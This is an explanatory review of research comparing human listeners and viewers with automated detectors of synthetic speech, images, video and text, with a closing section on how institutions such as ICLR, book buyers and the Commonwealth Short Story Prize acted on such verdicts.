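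How well a clone resembles the original also depends on the system and the speaker, so a result for one group of speakers may not apply to another. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of queer and transgender voices, listeners rated how closely clones from six systems resembled the original voices. LinaSpeech averaged 40 for gender-expansive speakers and 59 for others, but three other systems did slightly better with the gender-expansive speakers.

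*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. Fabricated speeches by politicians were harder to recognise with synthetic audio than with a voice actor's impersonation. Programs that check a speaker's identity also have trouble with synthetic voices. According to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the reference program in the ASVspoof detection competition had an equal error rate (EER) of 5% at telling real people apart. Its error rate was much higher for synthetic copies because it compares voices and doesn't look for signs of synthesis, so voice-login systems need a separate detector for synthetic speech.

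### Listeners and detectors on the same clips

Müller and colleagues ran an online game in which 472 people and a detector judged the same clips over 14,912 rounds. The clips came from the ASVspoof 2019 dataset and included 13 kinds of synthetic speech. Real recordings in that dataset tended to have silence at the start and end, unlike the synthetic ones. A detector that could use this shortcut was right 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for players after some practice.

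The researchers then trimmed the silence and used another detector, which did about as well as the players and had trouble with many of the same clips. The players and the detector were both right only 50–60% of the time on two advanced systems, one based on Tacotron 2 and one on WaveNet, and more than 95% of the time on three others. One system was hard for the detector but not for people. Its vocoder had been trained against a program that tried to tell its output from real speech, which may have removed traces a detector could use but left faults people could hear.

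Müller and Choong repeated the game with 1,768 players, 138 synthesisers and a new detector. Players caught 71.2% of the synthetic clips, about the same as in the first game (72.9%), but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech rather than worse at hearing signs of synthesis.

The figures don't fully support this. Greater suspicion alone would also have made players catch more fakes, about 80% of them by the bell-curve calculation. But d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players had also become worse at telling real clips from fakes. The first game's real clips were studio recordings, while the second game's included clips from the internet and from volunteers' own equipment, which might sound suspicious to anyone. The experiment therefore can't show how much public attitudes have changed.

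The new detector was right 94.5% of the time. Müller and Choong call this stable compared with 95.5% in 2021, but the earlier figure seems to belong to the detector that used the silences. The new detector was also trained partly on public data, which may have included collections that supplied the test clips.

People and the detector had trouble with different synthesisers this time. Players caught only 61% of clips from commercial services such as ElevenLabs, while the detector was right on more than 90% of them. The detector did worst on codec-based language models like VALL-E, at 84%, and on diffusion models, at 85%. Players caught 66% of the language-model clips, so these were fairly hard for both. Müller and Choong also cite a study by Warren and colleagues in which people and detectors made different mistakes, and beliefs about accents and noise misled people.

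If people and detectors make different mistakes, a person could correct some of a detector's errors. *Detection of Deepfake Environmental Audio* (2024) tested this with everyday sounds instead of speech. Listeners correctly accepted 71% of the real sounds that a detector had wrongly flagged, but they caught only 49% of the fakes it had missed. At least for those sounds, people were more useful for reviewing what the detector had flagged than for finding fakes it had missed.

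### New synthesisers, compression and telephone lines

ASVspoof has run since 2015 to encourage better protection for voice-based identity checks. Its fifth edition drew 53 teams. The organisers took real speech from nearly 2,000 people reading aloud on their own equipment, and tested detectors on 16 kinds of attack absent from the training data. The lowest EER was 8.6% for teams that used only the supplied data and 2.6% for teams that could start from models pretrained on other speech, according to *ASVspoof 5*. Two detectors that had done well in earlier editions had EERs of 29% and 36%.

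The organisers now rank teams by a weighted error measure instead of EER. It treats a false alarm on real speech as nearly twice as bad as a missed fake, because the organisers assume that most callers are genuine. They also tested each detector at a threshold fixed in advance. The top-ranked detector in the open contest would have accepted every fake, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold assumed a different scale. Wang and colleagues showed that converting the scores with a simple formula greatly improved its decisions.

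Older attacks can also be hard to detect. For teams restricted to the supplied data, the hardest was MaryTTS, an older program that joins short pieces of recorded speech. Detectors trained mostly on other methods may have missed it because those pieces are real speech. When teams could use pretrained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect.

Compression causes another kind of error. Detectors did worst on clips that had passed through Encodec, a neural codec, followed by clips with the narrow frequency range of ordinary telephone calls. Neural codecs leave marks like those of synthesisers, so a real voice can look synthetic after passing through a codec. Some participants asked the organisers what should count as fake speech. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), a detector was nearly perfect on every ASVspoof 5 attack, and its errors came from compressed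 recordings of real speech. Adding noise, echoes and other distortions to the training clips greatly reduced these errors.

A more recent detector's error rate varied more with the type of attack than with the type of compression. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.6%, with a range of 2.9% to 4.5% across types of compression and 0.5% to 7.7% across attacks.

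After the competition, Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open-contest entries on samples from other collections. The table gives the lowest and highest EER among the four.

| Collection | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone transmission | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, media compression | 10.6% | 14.9% |
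| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% |

All four did worse on every other collection, including those with older synthesisers. Those collections also contained different real speech, which can matter as much as the difference in fakes. *AUDETER* (2025) found that a detector's results for the same synthesiser depended on which real recordings it had to distinguish from the fakes.

Since then, detectors have improved on public test sets. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes one with an EER of 1.45% across 14 collections, using a single threshold. This is strong evidence that a detector can handle varied material, though mainly the kind researchers have already collected. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no speech from the synthesisers released in 2024 and 2025.

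Newer speech isn't always harder to detect. In *RVCBench*, the best of three detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 17% for Higgs and 4% for what appears to be its successor. For two versions of another system, Moss, the same detector's EERs were 27% and 8%. But its EER for CosyVoice was 26%, and another detector's was 57%, which means that the second detector tended to score the fakes as more real than the recordings.

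### Scores for whole sets of recordings

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers also use programs to rate synthesisers. Some of these compare a set of synthetic clips with a set of real ones. The Text-to-Speech Distribution Score, introduced in *TTSDS* (2024), makes this comparison separately for several factors, such as the speaker's identity, how easy the words are to understand, and *prosody* (the rhythm and melody of speech). For each factor, it measures features of every clip, and the score is high if the synthetic values are distributed much more like those of real speech than like those of noise. The overall score is the average across factors.

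A set of clips, like a batch of texts, can reveal repetition that no single clip shows. If a synthesiser gave every sentence the same pleasant intonation, the prosody score would fall.

Some factors match listeners' ratings better than others. In the original study, the intelligibility score agreed closely with listeners' ratings in one older collection but correlated negatively with them in another. Prosody seemed to matter more for modern systems, perhaps because nearly all of them are easy to understand. *TTSDS2* (2025) tested a revised version of the measure on 20 systems from 2022 or later, in four kinds of speech. Its correlation with listeners' ratings averaged 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was the only automatic measure tested that stayed above 0.5 in every comparison. A developer could use it to choose which systems to test with listeners, but not to replace the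 listening test.

The score can't replace a detector either, because it covers only the features its designers chose. Synthetic clips could match real ones on all those features and still contain the breaks in phase that a vocoder leaves.

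## Images and video: viewers, detectors and similarity scores

Detectors of synthetic pictures, like detectors of synthetic speech, can use regularities that people don't notice. Viewers mostly look for mistakes in what a picture shows, such as a hand with six fingers. Pictures from a new generator can be free of those mistakes and still contain many regularities that a program can detect.

### Invisible traces and visible mistakes

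Many generators first work out a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it in several steps, a process called *upsampling*. The simplest way to double the width is to copy each value, so that a row of brightness values 100, 120, 90 becomes 100, 100, 120, 120, 90, 90. Later steps often smooth the copies incompletely, so the two pixels of a pair stay slightly more alike than neighbours from different pairs. The difference can be far too small to see, but a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains half a million such pairs, so a program can measure even a tiny average difference. In a chart of the picture's frequencies, the repetition appears as regularly spaced peaks.

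A free detector called NPR looks for these relations between neighbouring pixels. Another, DIRE, has a diffusion model reconstruct the picture and measures how much it changes, on the theory that the model reproduces diffusion-generated pictures more faithfully than photographs. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled pictures and may use any trace that helps.

People use different clues. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, asked professional artists how they recognised AI-made pictures in the style of Japanese animation, and the most common answers included hands, hair, eyes and lines. In fantasy pictures, artists noticed armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't. Garbled lettering and inconsistent lighting are other familiar signs. Some visible mistakes are hard for people to notice, though. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake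 Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, point out that programs are often better than people at checking whether shadows, reflections and perspective are consistent.

Visible mistakes will probably disappear first because developers commonly tune diffusion models on people's ratings of quality and beauty, as Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) explain in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* People give lower ratings to an image with a sixth finger, but not to one with a faint pattern in the pixels. Some generators also learn to hide traces from programs. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one network is trained to make pictures that a second network, itself trained to spot fakes, will classify as real. This removes only the traces that the second network can find.

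Ha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Viewers without artistic training caught 68% of the pictures by Stable Diffusion XL but only 50% of those by Midjourney v6, a drop of 18 percentage points. The commercial detector Hive's rate dropped only six points, from 100% to 94%.

### Faces judged more real than photographs

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared viewers with a classifier more directly. The researchers generated faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN from Nvidia, and discarded any with visible faults such as warping. Each of 2,203 students rated 100 of these faces and 100 photographs on a scale from fake to real. A classifier trained to recognise GAN pictures correctly identified 97% of each kind. The students were right 49% of the time, calling 67% of the photographs and 69% of the synthetic faces real. Discarding the visibly faulty faces left viewers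 with almost nothing to go on, but enough traces of the generator remained for the classifier to detect. Because the researchers screened the faces by hand and used an old generator, the experiment doesn't show what traces remain in images from newer ones.

The students' slight preference for the synthetic faces repeats an older finding. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite Nightingale and Farid (2022) and Miller and colleagues (2023), who both found that people could not tell GAN faces from real ones. Nightingale and Farid's participants also rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy, and Miller and colleagues' participants judged them to be real more often than they did actual photographs, an effect called *AI hyperrealism*. One possible reason is that GAN faces tend to be average, so they fit people's idea of a normal face better than many real faces do. GPT-4.5 may have won most of its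 conversations for a similar reason. According to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, both earlier studies also linked realism to the training photographs, with StyleGAN2 producing more convincing White faces if White people are overrepresented in them.

Hyperrealism doesn't extend to every generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 photographs and 20 faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants did significantly better than chance, so they called the photographs real more often than the Firefly faces. Seeing a few labelled examples beforehand may have helped them.

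Roca and colleagues suggest that GANs, an older kind of generator, may be more convincing because they learned from amateur photographs and imitate them, whereas developers have tuned popular diffusion models towards a polished studio look that the public has learned to recognise. If so, people are partly detecting a style, which a user can change. Roca and colleagues obtained much more ordinary-looking pictures from the model Flux by requesting an amateur style, though they didn't test these on viewers. The study of familiar faces reports that viewers could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs, even though they saw them at a reasonable size and not on phones.

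None of these experiments used a generator released in 2026, so they can't show how well people or detectors do on the newest pictures. They do support the idea that traces can remain after visible mistakes disappear.

### Whether some viewers are better

Psychologists call people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces *super-recognisers*. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 283 of them with 381 people of ordinary ability. The super-recognisers were better at identifying GAN faces, both one at a time and beside real ones. Whatever makes people good at recognising faces therefore seems to help with this task, while general aptitudes may not. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiment, neither analytical thinking nor experience with technology predicted who would do well on faces. Ivory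 and colleagues found no sign that people who were good at judging faces were also good at judging voices.

Training has had mixed results. Ivory and colleagues cite one experiment in which feedback improved accuracy a little and another in which training made people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Groh and colleagues saw the same effect without any training. Recruited participants became about 0.9% more likely to call a video fake with each video they watched, but their overall accuracy didn't change.

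### What the averages say

Researchers often use *deepfake* for any AI-made or AI-altered material that looks real. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time on average (62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text). The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes 50%, so people may have been guessing. The interval for audio, 38% to 83%, is too wide to conclude that people judge sound better than images.

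A separate pooled measure, an odds ratio, corresponded to an accuracy of 39%, significantly below chance, whereas the other measure put accuracy above chance. Giving people help, such as feedback or AI support, raised average accuracy to 65%.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, significantly above chance. Accuracy was higher for real faces than for synthetic ones. Experiments designed to improve detection averaged 62.2%.

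Results varied widely between studies, probably in large part because researchers chose their pictures differently. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed faulty pictures. Another team, whose work Kellogg Insight describes, generated 3,000 pictures and kept the 450 that looked most like photographs. An average over such collections is weak evidence of how well people would judge the pictures they see in daily life.

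Roca and colleagues used Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not" to test how well people can tell real pictures from generated ones. The quiz mixed 350 real pictures with easy and difficult ones from several generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time.

Two thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the average player, whose score Roca and colleagues call slightly better than flipping a coin. Players caught 63% of the AI pictures and, according to the paper's totals, wrongly flagged about 41% of the real ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of nearly 0.6, which is a weak but real ability to tell the two apart. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) found almost the same d′ with other pictures, with people catching 56% of the AI pictures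 and wrongly flagging 33% of the photographs.

Players judged pictures of people most accurately, at 65%, and landscapes least accurately, at 59%, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). They were right less than half the time about GAN faces and about photographs in which a program had replaced one object (*inpainting*). Yet the three pictures that misled the most players were all real. Only 12.6% of players thought a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan was real. A fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's blades, and the light looked unnatural. Microsoft's own detector, still in development, was right more than 95% of the time about both real and AI pictures.

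### Artists and detectors on the same artworks

Ha and colleagues tested whether artists are better than other people at recognising AI-made pictures. They collected 280 works by 53 artists, in seven styles from watercolour to photography, and used five generators to make 350 pictures from descriptions of some of those works. The human judges were 177 members of the public, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered online, and 13 artists known for their experience identifying AI pictures. Each person saw 20 pictures. The table leaves out "not sure" answers.

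| Judge | AI pictures caught | Human works wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 59% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Expert artists | 85% | 21% | 1.9 |
| Hive | 97% | 0% | – |
| Optic | 99% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Illuminarty | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| DE-FAKE | 44% | 42% | 0.1 |

(A d′ for Hive would be infinite, because it made no false accusations. With 280 human works, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%.)

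The first three detectors are commercial. Ha and colleagues trained DE-FAKE, a research method, on pictures made from everyday captions. It was right 92% of the time on similar pictures but only 50% of the time on pictures made from descriptions of art, so its failure is another case of distribution shift. Illuminarty caught nearly all the machine-generated images but also flagged two thirds of the human works, so it performed worse than the average professional artist.

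The experts explained what they had seen in six AI pictures that had misled many of the professionals. One drawing had lines that belonged to neither pencil nor charcoal. A watercolour had white painted over dark, which can't be done in watercolour because the paint is transparent. Anyone can see these details, but a viewer needs to know how artists work to recognise them as clues. The same knowledge also led experts to mistake human work for AI. In one person's painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and the experts took the painter's error for a machine's.

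Experts identified 65% of Firefly's images as machine-generated, a lower share than for any other generator in the test. The detector Hive also had its lowest rate on Firefly, at 91%. Ha and colleagues attribute both results to Firefly being new, which meant neither the experts nor the detectors had seen many of its images. The experts' figure is based on only about two dozen verdicts.

Ha and colleagues recommend combining people with detectors, but their own results support this only for pictures that someone has tampered with. They combined the detector Hive with one expert by taking the more confident verdict. On ordinary pictures, this was right 92% of the time, compared with 98% for Hive alone. Changes too small to see can reverse a detector's verdict, and one kind cut the share of AI pictures that Hive caught from 97% to 68%. On pictures with such changes, the combination was right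 93% of the time, compared with 87% for Hive and 85% for an expert.

### Video, and what people do with a detector's answer

Groh and colleagues compared people with the program that won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with 2,116 teams. The contest's videos last ten seconds and show unknown actors, some with altered faces. The technology site Input reported that the winner's accuracy fell from 82.6% on the contest's public videos to 65.2% on new ones.

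In the main experiment, people judged single videos, including 50 drawn at random from the new ones. The 304 participants recruited through Prolific were right 66% of the time, and the program was right 80% of the time. People and the program did about equally well on real videos, but people caught only 57% of the fakes, compared with 84% for the program. Averaging everyone's answers for each video raised human accuracy to 76%. The sample happened to be easier for the program than the full set of 4,000 new videos, on which it was right 65% of the time, so people might have matched it on the full set.

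People and the program made different mistakes. The program gave fake videos of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un and the Russian president Vladimir Putin only a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake, respectively. Most of the recruited participants did better than the program on these videos, perhaps because they knew something about the two leaders. In a separate experiment with pairs of videos, people were 5.6 percentage points less accurate when the videos were upside down. Such manipulations mostly made no difference to the program. Since turning a face upside down also makes it harder to recognise, people were probably using their ordinary face perception.

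After answering, participants saw the program's estimate and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022). But when the program was wrong, its estimate often made their answers worse. Groh and colleagues conclude that people with access to the program's estimate do better than either people or the program alone. For individuals, this is true if the program's accuracy is 65%, but the program alone scored 80% on the 50 sampled videos. The average viewer would have done better on those videos by copying the program, though no viewer could have known that in advance.

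Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also tested people and detectors on 70 videos from the contest's collection. This time the 1,901 students did better, at 63% correct against 49% for the better of two detectors. That detector caught 83% of the fakes but also flagged 86% of the real videos. The picture detector was designed for GAN faces like those in the test, whereas neither video detector had trained on the contest's videos, so the two halves of the study don't show that detectors are good at pictures and people at video. *Deepfake detection* (2020) likewise tested two detectors trained on other collections, and they struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot.

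All these viewers knew that some of the videos were fake. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who weren't told to look for fakes were right only 51% of the time. Most people who see a video online aren't checking whether it is genuine either. The comparison with Groh and colleagues' 66% is rough because the participants and procedures differed.

### Scores for whole sets of pictures

Developers who want to compare generators rarely run experiments with viewers. The usual substitute is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A network called Inception, originally trained to name the objects in photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. The developer calculates the average of each feature over the real pictures, and how strongly the features vary and vary together, then does the same for the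 generated ones. This amounts to fitting a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, to each set. The score is the distance between the two curves:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

μ_r and μ_g are the lists of averages for real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are the tables of variances and covariances, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. A lower score is better, and 0 means the two fitted curves are identical. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

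Suppose the feature averages 10 in real pictures, with a standard deviation of 3. A generator whose pictures average 12, with the same standard deviation, gets an FID of 4. A generator whose pictures average 10 but have a standard deviation of only 1 also gets a 4, because its pictures are too much alike. FID can detect a lack of variety, but readers can't tell from the score alone which fault a generator has.

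A detector can sometimes tell real pictures from generated ones even when FID is 0. If a feature is −1 in half of the real pictures and 1 in the other half, and follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 in the generated ones, FID is 0. Yet a detector that checked whether the value was exactly −1 or 1 would almost never be wrong. FID also depends entirely on the features Inception measures, and Inception, which was trained to name objects, may ignore much of what makes a picture look real.

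Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 measures for evaluating image generators with human judgements. People found pictures from the best diffusion models the most realistic, but FID and other common measures didn't reflect this. The researchers traced the problem to the image features that the measures use, and recommend taking these from DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels. They also checked whether generators had memorised their training pictures, since copying them would produce a good score. Generators memorised pictures from a small, simple collection but not necessarily from a large one.

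In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a human alternative consisting of two standard tests in which people judge whether pictures are real. One test shows pictures briefly and measures how long people need to see them to tell real from generated. The cheaper version has no time limit and counts mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on six GANs and got consistent results when they resampled the data. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) reports that both versions ranked the GANs in the same order on a collection of faces.

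HYPE and FID each measure something the other misses. HYPE's judges see pictures one at a time, so a generator that could make only one perfect face would score well on HYPE and badly on FID.

### Detectors on material in circulation

Most of the detectors so far were tested on pictures that researchers had made. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites in 52 languages. All the images and videos show realistic faces.

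The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. The first two columns are averages for three free detectors per medium. The "After training" column gives the score of the best of the three after the researchers trained it further on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

| Medium | Free detectors, original test data | Free detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best free detector after training | Best commercial detector |
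|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their table implies about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The free detectors lost about nine tenths or more of their advantage over guessing. NPR, which looks for traces of upsampling, fell from 0.98 to 0.53. A trace that identifies one laboratory's pictures may be missing from another generator's, or may not survive editing and reposting. According to Kellogg Insight, detectors often fail on cropped or compressed pictures, though Hive still caught 92% of Ha and colleagues' AI pictures after heavy compression.

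Further training helped much more with video and audio than with images, probably because there were too few images to learn from. The best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time. It was almost always correct when it flagged an image, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Part of the fall comes from how the researchers collected the material. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether the items were real, so the collection is harder to classify than an ordinary sample of what circulates online. The commercial detectors' figures for audio are probably too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

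Chandra and colleagues conclude that no commercial detector matches human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. They based that estimate on how often their own labellers agreed with each other. The labellers searched the web for original versions and read fact-checkers' reports, while the detectors had only the file. The comparison therefore suggests that finding an image's source works better than examining the image, whether by eye or with software, but it doesn't show that people see more in an image than a program detects.

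Detectors can also fail because of who or what appears in a picture. A detector trained on celebrities' faces did significantly worse on other people, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*. In the 2024 collection, video detectors were 31% less accurate when some faces in a video were fake and others real, since most such programs are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout. Players of Microsoft's quiz had similar trouble with photographs in which only one object was artificial.

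## What happens when institutions rely on a verdict

In an experiment, the researchers know who made each item and can mark every verdict right or wrong. A teacher, an editor or a prize jury usually doesn't know, and neither do researchers when they test new material. When Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on recent American news articles, it flagged about four of the 812 that Pangram had labelled human. Those flags may be false alarms, or they may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

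Records of real use can show how often readers suspect texts and detectors flag them, whether they pick out the same texts, and what institutions do next. The records can't show which judgments are correct unless something besides the text reveals its source, such as a publication date before language models existed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes detectors as "a second fallible instrument", so when a reader and a detector disagree, either could be wrong.

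### From error rates to numbers of people

An institution can still use error rates from experiments to estimate how many mistakes it will make. Suppose it receives 10,000 texts, of which machines wrote 1,000. The table compares a detector with human readers. The detector flags 97% of machine texts and 0.01% of human ones, as Gemini did in the tests by Desai and colleagues. The readers flag 57% of machine texts and 52% of human ones, like the novices who judged American articles. The middle row assumes that a new model has cut the share of machine texts the detector flags to 34%, as GPT-5.4 did to Pangram's on scientific abstracts.

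| Judge | Correct flags | False flags | Machine texts missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, familiar models | 970 | 1 | 30 | 99.9% |
| Detector, unfamiliar model | 340 | 1 | 660 | 99.7% |
| Novice readers | 570 | 4,680 | 430 | 11% |

The novices would accuse more than half of the human authors, and only 11% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 10% if they picked texts at random.

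The detector misses 660 texts from the unfamiliar model, but nearly every text it flags is still machine-generated. An institution that investigates only flagged texts would find no sign that its detector had stopped working well.

A novice's opinion, such as that of a teacher without special skill who agrees that a flagged essay sounds like AI, also adds almost nothing to a detector's flag. Before anyone reads a text, the odds that a machine wrote it are 1 to 9. The detector's flag multiplies those odds by 97/0.01, or 9,700. A novice's flag multiplies them by 57/52, or about 1.1.

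The estimate of one false flag is uncertain because it rests on a single error in 9,687 human texts. The true rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean about five false flags. The proportion of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many of the texts machines wrote. If they wrote only ten of the 10,000, the same detector would flag about ten texts correctly and one falsely, so about one accusation in eleven would be wrong.

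### What a flag means for a student

Las Vergnas (2026) notes in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* that Turnitin cautions against basing a decision against a student solely on its AI-writing report. His own objection would apply even to an error-free detector. He imagines one researcher who has a language model construct an argument and accepts it without examination, and another who develops and tests the same argument in a long exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical wording. Any detector must give the two texts the same verdict, although the researchers did very different amounts of thinking.

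A teacher who wants to know whether a student did the thinking needs evidence beyond the verdict, such as notes, successive drafts or a conversation. Las Vergnas also ran Pangram on different versions of a few texts, and sometimes a sentence he hadn't changed ended up in a passage with a different label. These informal trials don't give an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a passage's label as proof about any one sentence in it.

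### Peer reviews at an AI conference

In November 2025 an AI researcher named Neubig became suspicious of peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. He found them wordy and full of bullet points, and they asked for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally request, according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). He offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan all the submissions and reviews. Pangram's chief executive replied the next day, and the company screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

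Pangram classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. TechStory reports that Pangram classified 199 of the papers, about 1%, as fully machine-generated.

Nobody knows who wrote each review, but the company partly checked its detector by running it on the conference's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use. The detector labelled about one in 10,000 "heavily edited" by AI and none fully machine-generated. Even if it wrongly gave one review in 10,000 the most serious label, that would account for only about eight of the 15,899. False alarms could explain the result only if reviewers' own writing had changed a great deal in three years. The check doesn't measure how many machine-written reviews the detector missed.

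The label also describes only the wording. A reviewer might read a paper carefully, note its faults and have a model write them up. The conference's announced penalties depend more on faults that a person can confirm. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the organisers can reject a reviewer's own papers for false claims, invented references or signs of careless use of a language model, after senior members of the programme committee have examined the case. The organisers also said they would use automated tools to look for breaches. The detector flags reviews for people to examine, and they decide what was wrong, which suits a tool that can process 75,800 reviews but can't show whether a reviewer did the work.

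Screening with a general-purpose model could also undermine the anonymity that peer review often relies on. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference, which had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

### Books and their buyers

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, most of them non-fiction. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer alleged that a machine had written the book. For books about generative AI, the share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews), and all 13 were reviews of the same three titles.

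Two reviewers were certainly wrong, because the books they accused were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Other reviewers had better evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist or a colouring book showing a carrot-like figure with leaves growing out of its head. But of the 36 accusations the study could classify, seven gave no evidence, and most of the rest cited style, shallow content or poor writing.

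A book's subject seems to affect whether dissatisfied readers say AI wrote it. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also alleged machine authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. Books about AI may contain more machine text, so the difference doesn't prove prejudice. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, whereas the expert readers of American articles associated machines with nearly perfect grammar.

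Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained machine text. In 20% of the novels, Pangram labelled more than a quarter of the passages as something other than human-written. These books accounted for 12.1% of sales in the period around their release, and the most successful took in $643,000.

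In early 2023, nearly all sales were of books with no flagged passages. Pangram therefore seems to rarely flag human-written novels, unless authors' style has changed since then. The 20% could be too low, because Pangram misses nearly all text by models fine-tuned on an author's books. The figure also includes books in which a model only edited the author's sentences, since the researchers counted every label except "human-written".

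The two studies covered different books, so they can't show how often buyers and Pangram agree. Novels with a lot of flagged text sold less on average, but buyers may simply have liked them less or not known their authors. Suspicion didn't visibly hurt the bestsellers. The most-accused book had an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said a machine had written it.

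Publishers sometimes act on a verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it largely machine-generated.

### Literary prizes

In May 2026, readers accused Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, of using AI for "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude about it and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Granta's Sigrid Rausing said that "perhaps we never will know".

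Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot whether a story was machine-generated. Desai and colleagues argue that this approach would have worked a few months later, because the latest models match the detector Pangram. But their accuracy doesn't show that the version Granta used was equally good, and it can't establish whether any single story was machine-generated.

Pangram flagged three of the five regional winners' stories, including Nazir's, but none of the winning stories from before 2025, Scroll.in reports. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, explains that the Commonwealth Foundation, which organises the prize, interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and was satisfied that AI had not written any of the stories. The foundation chose not to use AI tools, partly because of concerns about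 authors' consent. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports.

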